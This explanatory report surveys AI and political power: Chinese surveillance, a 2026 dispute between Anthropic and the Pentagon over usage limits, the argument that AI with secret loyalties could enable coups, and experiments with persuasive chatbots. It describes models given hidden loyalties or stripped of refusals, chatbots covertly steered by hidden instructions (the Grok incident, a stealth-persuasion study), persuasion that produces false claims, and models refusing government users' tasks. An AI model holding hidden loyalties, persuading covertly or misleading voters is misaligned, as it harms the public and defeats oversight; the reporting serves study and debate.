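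Surveillance also covers some languages better than others. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, were not good enough at Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor opinion in them. Companies have little reason to invest in such small markets, so the state is funding models for these languages itself. These models could help the state enforce the Ethnic Unity Law of 2026, which forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law this broad, but question the common assumption that China's surveillance system is ready to enforce it.

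### How police contracts helped the suppliers

Police purchases also made the firms that sold face recognition more productive. Beraja and colleagues studied firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops.

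Money is part of the explanation, but data may matter more. Face recognition improves as it learns from more faces, and a police contract can give a firm access to street camera footage that no private company could collect. The firm can use what it learns in products for shops as well as for the police. Police suppliers released between four and ten more products, depending on the method, than firms whose first contract came from another public body in an area with as much unrest. This comparison is meant to separate the effect of the data from the general benefits of government business.

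These figures count registered products regardless of quality, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that most were small advances. They also found no sign that the contracts harmed other face recognition firms, though they could not check whether talent and money had moved away from other kinds of AI. If the findings are right, repression and innovation support each other in this industry, because unrest leads to contracts that improve the technology, and better technology makes later unrest easier to control.

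### Exports to other governments

A police contract also roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would begin to export. In a later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four researchers (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

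About half of China's surveillance AI deals were with democracies. But compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies, unlike mature ones, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in unrest.

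The evidence is less clear on whether the technology kept rulers in power. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine. The quality of elections also declined more where governments bought Chinese AI during unrest, but the researchers do not conclude that AI caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to tighten control may buy cameras and weapons and harass the opposition at the same time. There was a similar decline where governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, though that result is less certain.

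### A British police force in court

Democracies use the same technology under different constraints. South Wales Police scanned the faces of shoppers in Cardiff in December 2017 and of people at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The software compared each face with a watchlist and deleted the data almost immediately if it found no match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was present both times, took the force to court.

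In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It had not properly assessed the risks to privacy or done enough to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

The ruling did not ban face recognition. The judges considered the effect on Bridges himself proportionate, and the force later resumed scanning under new rules. In August 2025 the British government announced ten more face recognition vans for seven police forces.

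Hong Kong is planning a larger system with fewer such safeguards. In September 2026 its leader, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would combine data from government departments in real time. A senior official said it was not meant for surveillance, but Human Rights in China points out that it would include police systems. The official's assurance offers more protection if citizens can take the police to court for breaking it. Human Rights in China also calls for clear limits on access to the data and for independent oversight.

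### When surveillance fails

East Germany had one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history and still collapsed. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 2,500 active members of opposition groups. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, most of whom could not have been on any list of activists. The economist Timur Kuran attributes such surprises to what he calls preference falsification, in which people who fear punishment pretend to support the government. As a result, neither the ruler nor their neighbours know how many would join a protest that seemed likely to succeed.

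AI does not automatically solve this problem, because a model trained on social media in a repressive country learns from posts by people who are careful about what they write. Repression makes the data less informative, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the digital dictator's dilemma. But private messages, purchases and movements are harder to fake than public posts, and AI can analyse all of them. A ruler with this data might understand the population much better than the Stasi did, though still not well enough to know what people would do if fear suddenly disappeared.

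Surveillance has not prevented all protests in China. In November 2022, people in many cities demonstrated against the government's Covid lockdowns, often holding up blank sheets of paper. The police used phone data and face recognition to trace participants afterwards, but the government still dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were damaging the economy.

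Surveillance also can't guarantee that security forces will carry out orders. Bangladesh's government had spent heavily on monitoring phones and the internet before mass protests began in the summer of 2024. Security forces killed hundreds of people, but the crowds kept growing. The army then refused to use force against the protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled on 5 August. Identifying organisers is most useful to a government when there are few of them and the police are loyal.

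### Citizens who monitor officials

The same technology lets citizens watch the government. In 2016, activists in Brazil started Operação Serenata de Amor to check the expenses of members of parliament. Page describes how its software, Rosie, picks out suspicious claims and publishes them for anyone to examine. Checking expense claims by hand would take far more time than most volunteers have.

Rosie works because Brazil's lower house publishes its members' expenses. In a country that keeps these expenses secret, citizens could have better software and still find nothing, while the police can order a phone company to hand over its records. Even with good data, a suspicious claim has consequences only if a newspaper can report it and a court or voters can punish the politician. AI therefore helps citizens most where they already have rights to information and free elections, and it may widen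 the difference between democracies and autocracies.

### What depends on China's institutions

The ability to pick one face out of a crowd transfers to other countries more easily than the political and economic patterns seen in China. The link between protest and police purchases probably depends on the political system, since mature democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI when they had unrest. The effect on later protest depends on what the police can do after identifying someone. Identifying a peaceful marcher in Cardiff gives the police no grounds to detain her, because she has committed no crime, whereas police in China can threaten a protester's job or hold her without a court's approval. The benefit to suppliers depends on their access to police data, which privacy law would restrict in many countries, though government contracts have also helped technology companies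 in democracies, including the United States.

All the Chinese protest data predate ChatGPT, so they measure the effect of software that could recognise faces but not understand conversations. AGI could do the remaining work of censors and intelligence analysts, including the judgements that companies still hire people to make. A government without robots would still need obedient police officers, but it could replace its analysts with AI. Some analysts now delay orders, warn targets or leak files, and the closest substitute for that resistance would be any limits the AI's developer had set on surveillance.

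## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

In 2026 the United States military excluded the AI developer Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, would accept no limits except the law. Two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had acted legally.

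### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users already ruled out the disputed surveillance and weapons uses, and the Pentagon did not regard those terms as a security risk. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

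The conflict began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records to show where each person goes and whom they meet.

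Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could prohibit these uses.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

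Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic responded that it supported all lawful national security uses except the two in dispute. Within hours, its rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

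Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Two days earlier, Michael had written a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts, two conclusions

The Pentagon relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But after Anthropic delivers a model to military systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other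 AI model whose workings are opaque.

The remaining reason was that officials distrusted Anthropic, partly because it had criticised them in the press. Lin concluded that they had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for this criticism. MeriTalk reports that she blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

The federal appeals court in Washington had already shown more deference to the military in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

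In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a disagreement about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. In Katsas's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

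| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal procurement |
| Whose actions count as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Unlawfully denied before the penalty | Fair, although it came afterwards |
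| Outcome | Designation blocked | Designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skilful control, so the company's motives did not matter. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, describes her dissent and shares her concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

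The courts were judging the same events, so wording cannot explain why they disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's account makes the practical concerns look weak. The refusals she describes happened when a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement about the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned Claude's use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

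However, Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because a model that unexpectedly refuses a task can ruin an operation. At the hearing in May he called the model unpredictable, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a poor reason to single out Anthropic's model, since it applies to every language model and the military should be careful with all of them.

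On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

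Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government's exclusion of Anthropic was never complete. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

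### The case against a company veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The democratic argument behind this accusation is serious. Voters can remove a president, and their representatives can change the law or cut the military's budget, but they cannot remove Amodei. If his company is allowed to refuse to support surveillance, another could refuse to help defend an ally or enforce a tax its owners dislike. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object strongly to another company's.

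Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military and maintains that its limits concern broad kinds of use. But Michael recalled that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer who has to call a company during an attack does not fully control the operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, but requiring a call for an exception would give it such a role.

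Refusing to sell something is different from deciding policy, as long as the government can buy it elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement supports his claim. In 2026 Anthropic could inconvenience the Pentagon but could not stop its work. A company that developed AGI two years before anyone else would have far more power, because no other supplier could do the same work. The argument against a company veto therefore gets stronger as AI improves, and would get stronger still if fewer companies could make it.

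The state also had more ways to harm the company than the company had to harm the state. Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars. It could afford a long lawsuit, and in November it still became one of the most valuable companies in the world. A small contractor might go bankrupt before a court heard its case, and other companies may give in without a public dispute. Hegseth's broadest order would have affected even companies that used Claude for work unrelated to defence. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later narrowed the order in court and accepted that contractors could use Claude for other customers.

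Congress could settle part of the question. In July a defence bill contained a ban on designating American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a law would let companies refuse terms without being designated a risk for it, though the Pentagon could still buy from other companies instead.

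### Refusal as a check on power

The opposing argument starts from the premise that governments need people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to arrest opponents illegally needs police to make the arrests, clerks to find the addresses and guards to run the prisons. Any of them can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist. Leaders who expect this may never give the order. Most people never need to use the power to refuse themselves, but they benefit from others having it.

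Germany's Kapp Putsch shows how refusing to cooperate can defeat a coup. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the elected government fled, and the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Many senior civil servants would not take his orders, and the central bank would not release money without an authorised signature. A general strike stopped trains and cut off power. Kapp had enough soldiers to occupy the ministries, but he could not govern without cooperation, and he gave up after four days.

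Refusal can also endanger democracy, because soldiers and officials may follow their conscience in refusing lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. Earlier in the same episode, the elected government had asked the army to stop the rebels, but most commanders were unwilling to fight them.

An illegal order is usually easier to carry out when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the chance that the other 10 all obey is about 60%. The real odds would differ, because fear and courage spread between people, and a leader can often replace one person who refuses.

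Copies of an AI model have all had the same training, so they are less independent of one another than soldiers, who have different families, religions and political views. If one copy obeys or refuses an order, the others will probably do the same, so AI could be a very strong check on the people giving orders or no check at all.

In *Anthropic Statement from Dario Amodei on Our Discussions*, Amodei made the related argument that fully autonomous weapons cannot yet be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops. He was mainly discussing reliability, but the judgement that keeps soldiers from shooting the wrong person can also stop them from deliberately shooting protesters.

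The best democratic argument for Anthropic's position is that if machines do the surveillance and fighting, the developer may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. The law alone may not be enough, because the executive usually decides first what is lawful, and a secret programme can run for years before a judge sees it. A company that refuses in advance makes the dispute public while voters and Congress can still respond.

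A company is a poor replacement for thousands of soldiers and officials as a check on the government, though. Its decision depends on a few executives who want to win contracts, and the government can switch to a competitor. The check works only if all capable suppliers refuse, or if their employees refuse to build what the executives have agreed to sell. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. These employees still have influence because AI companies need them, but they would lose much of it if AI took over research and engineering.

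### AI that is loyal to a few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. They argue that people who wanted to seize power have always needed many others to help them or at least not resist. Advanced AI could remove that need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and experts. The danger comes from leaders of companies as well as governments.

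They name three conditions that would make it worse. Leaders might deploy AI that obeys them personally instead of the law or the office they hold. People who help build an AI system might give it a secret loyalty that later users cannot detect. Or a small group might have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

They propose safeguards that address each of these conditions. Developers and governments should adopt rules that AI must not help anyone take power illegally, and that official systems must follow the law instead of one person's wishes. Independent experts should audit models for secret loyalties, and developers should protect the training process from tampering, including by their own staff. Several institutions should have access to the most capable systems, so that those who supervise a government are not much weaker than those who run it. AI development should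 also not be concentrated in a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

Nobody has tested this argument on a real case, because no AI can yet replace an army or a civil service. It does well at explaining a known historical obstacle and identifying what would remove it, but it is weaker as a forecast. A group with powerful AI would still face courts, foreign governments, rival companies and a population that might not cooperate, and nobody knows how much AI would help it overcome them all.

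The dispute over Claude shows how difficult the safeguards would be to introduce. A model designed to refuse unlawful orders might not do what a military user asks, and the appeals court accepted this kind of uncertainty as grounds for exclusion. But the Pentagon fears that a supplier could secretly control its systems, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the same danger. An independent audit could help by showing the Pentagon that the company had no hidden control, and showing Congress that the model would not simply obey whoever was in charge.

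### When software takes over officials' decisions

Civil servants make millions of decisions that the law leaves partly to their judgement. An official may decide whether a late application deserves an exception or whether a hospital can manage without a contract. In 2025 Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used AI to assess whether the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, could manage without particular contracts.

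A DOGE engineer with no experience in health care quickly built a tool that used a language model to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, which he labelled "munchable". The news organisation ProPublica examined the code and reported in June 2025 that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model was given only about the first 10,000 characters of each one. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

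The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so the tool may not have caused those decisions. A better model would also make fewer mistakes. It could read every contract in full, apply the same standard to each and record its reasons, and it would have no personal ties to suppliers. These advantages matter because an official's discretion can hide laziness, prejudice or corruption, and citizens often cannot find out why one applicant received an exception and another did not.

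Officials can also use discretion to obstruct the law. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Software that followed the ruling would have issued the licences. An elected government needs officials to carry out policies they dislike, and automation could make implementation more reliable.

But even a perfectly accurate tool would answer only the question it was asked. An employee who knows the laboratory can point out that cancelling a maintenance contract will make an expensive machine useless. If her superiors ignore her, she can put her objection in writing, warn Congress or resign. The engineer's instructions contained his own idea of which services were unnecessary, and the model applied it to thousands of contracts without objecting. If staff had done the work, the policy's backers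 would have had to persuade, or at least get past, many people who knew the hospitals.

Having a person sign off on each result preserves this check only if that person has enough time and knowledge to disagree. Someone who must sign off on 500 decisions a day will mostly accept what the software recommends. Governments could instead automate routine approvals and require a named official to decide on refusals, cancellations and penalties. Citizens would then get help faster, and decisions that could harm them would still need a person who can object.

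### Could machines preserve the check?

Militaries usually adopt new technology slowly, which gives legislatures time to write rules. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic and allowed 180 days to remove the company's products. Replacing infantry would take far longer than replacing software. But the check that comes from needing people's cooperation can weaken long before AI replaces every soldier. AI can do office work, such as choosing whom to investigate, without robots, and it has already replaced teams of analysts in a Chinese intelligence office. Surveillance can also discourage protest, so a government might need fewer soldiers.

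People will also have to repair the machines, at least until robots can do it. Electricians and railway workers helped to defeat Kapp by joining the general strike, which shows that workers far from the fighting can have great influence. A modern army of drones would depend on mechanics, power companies and chip suppliers. However, a mechanic may not know what order a drone will later receive, while someone told to fire at a crowd knows what he is refusing. Maintenance workers could stop a conflict that lasted for weeks, but would be much less likely to prevent a single illegal order.

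The most promising objection is that developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders. The threat of dismissal or prison would not deter such a model, and every copy could refuse at once. It might protect citizens better than soldiers do, since many soldiers have obeyed terrible orders. But today's models are not dependable enough. They sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, and even lawyers are often unsure whether an order is legal. A model also has only the information its users give it, so an official could mislead it by describing a peaceful opponent as a terrorist.

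Whoever controls the model can also retrain it. A leader has to replace a soldier who refuses orders on grounds of conscience, but with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the leader might remove its refusals without anyone outside noticing. The protection those refusals offer would therefore depend on people who could inspect the model and had the power to stop its use.

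Congress could require military models to refuse clearly illegal orders, as American soldiers already must, and require testing by inspectors who do not answer to the president. Elected representatives would then set the limits, which would address much of the objection to a company veto. Because every supplier would have to follow the same limits, the Pentagon would have no reason to prefer one with fewer scruples. However, the president's party may also control Congress. If both the law and company limits fail, people can still refuse to carry out orders, as long as governments need large numbers of them to do so.

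## Experiments on chatbots that persuade voters

Politicians in a democracy have to persuade voters, and chatbots could talk with each voter individually on their behalf. Two large studies published in December 2025 found that such conversations can change political opinions more than advertising usually does. Both studies measured how persuasive chatbots affect people who talk to them. Other researchers have tested whether voters would have such conversations outside an experiment.

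### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots during three national election campaigns. In the United States, they asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly paired each person with a chatbot that promoted one of the two, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*. Random assignment let each group serve as a comparison for the other. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

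Two months before the American presidential election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections, opposition voters moved by about 10 points (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It also describes an experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect was above 10 points. The American presidential result may be smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump, while few people had thought much about psychedelics.

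### Conversations about issues

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' ratings afterwards.

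The average effect was 9.4 points. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive:

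| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

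The extra training taught a second model to predict which replies change minds, using 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

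Personal information mattered much less than common fears of individually targeted propaganda suggest. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages or for interactive ones. The second finding conflicts with the British result, though the British study was unusually large.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims a chatbot made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions tested. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Lin and colleagues similarly found that their chatbots became far less persuasive when they were not allowed to use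 facts.

But the instruction does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models. The average effect hardly changed, and GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17 points to 13.

### False claims and false beliefs

The changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the British study, 81% of claims were mostly accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

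The false claims do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. If so, a ban on false claims would make political chatbots more accurate but leave most of their influence intact.

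In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they promoted right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stay factual. The researchers checked the claims with an AI fact-checker that they had compared with professional fact-checkers. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern.

Chatbots can also use facts to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 argued against their specific reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine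 trials of this kind. The dialogues also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than trust in AI.

The same method can also work against true beliefs. Other experiments have used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot corrects or misleads voters depends largely on who writes its instructions.

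### From points on a scale to votes

A four-point shift on a 100-point scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote. Someone whose support for Trump falls from 80 to 76 will still vote for him, while someone who goes from 52 to 48 might not. Rand said that about one in 25 American participants, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a different voting intention after the conversation (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

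In a hypothetical state with 5 million voters, half oppose the candidate who is using the chatbot. If all 2.5 million opponents talked to it and one in 25 switched, that candidate would gain 100,000 votes and the rival would lose 100,000. The margin would move by 200,000 votes, or four percentage points, which would decide many elections.

But most people would never have the conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, about 22,000 of the 2.5 million opponents would have the conversation and about 880 would switch. If only a third of those who switched still felt the same way a month later, on election day, the margin would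 move by about 600 votes, compared with Trump's winning margin of about 10,700 in Michigan in 2016.

The number of conversations therefore matters far more than another point or two of persuasiveness. If half the opponents talked to the chatbot the day before the election, the margin would move by 100,000 votes.

### Chatbots compared with advertisements and people

Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But those advertisements were tested on different people in different elections, so a direct comparison of chatbots and advertisements is better evidence.

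In the direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 were no more persuasive than videos that argued for the same policies. The newer models tested by Chen, Kalla and Le raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, compared with 13.5 for a video. The models may have done better partly because they had more time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven exchanges.

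A chatbot can persuade each person more than an advertisement does and still cost a campaign more per vote. Chen and colleagues estimated that a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertisements. They assumed that a chatbot works as well in real life as in an experiment, but that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts. With the median guess of 14%, a vote would cost about $7 with advertisements.

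Chatbots have also proved more persuasive than elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 such debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, but the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

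The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. These conversations were all in writing, so they do not show how a chatbot would compare with a volunteer at someone's front door.

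### Changing minds and getting people to act

A change of opinion affects politics only if people act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. By contrast, the written statements about AI that Battiston and colleagues tested did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

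The chatbots that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most people to sign the petition. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The best way to get signatures combined several methods, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when to act. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

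A campaign might therefore gain more from chatbots that get its own supporters to vote than from ones that try to convert opponents. This is a guess, because signing a petition takes a few minutes at a computer, while voting may require registration, travel and time off work.

### Persuasion in everyday use

An AI company with millions of users could try to persuade voters by changing its chatbot's hidden instructions, without having to advertise for people to talk to it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place, but a subtler attempt might go undetected.

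Velez and colleagues tested such an attempt with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot service the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

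Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that corresponds to a shift in support of 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 points from the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

The hidden arguments were rare and short. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

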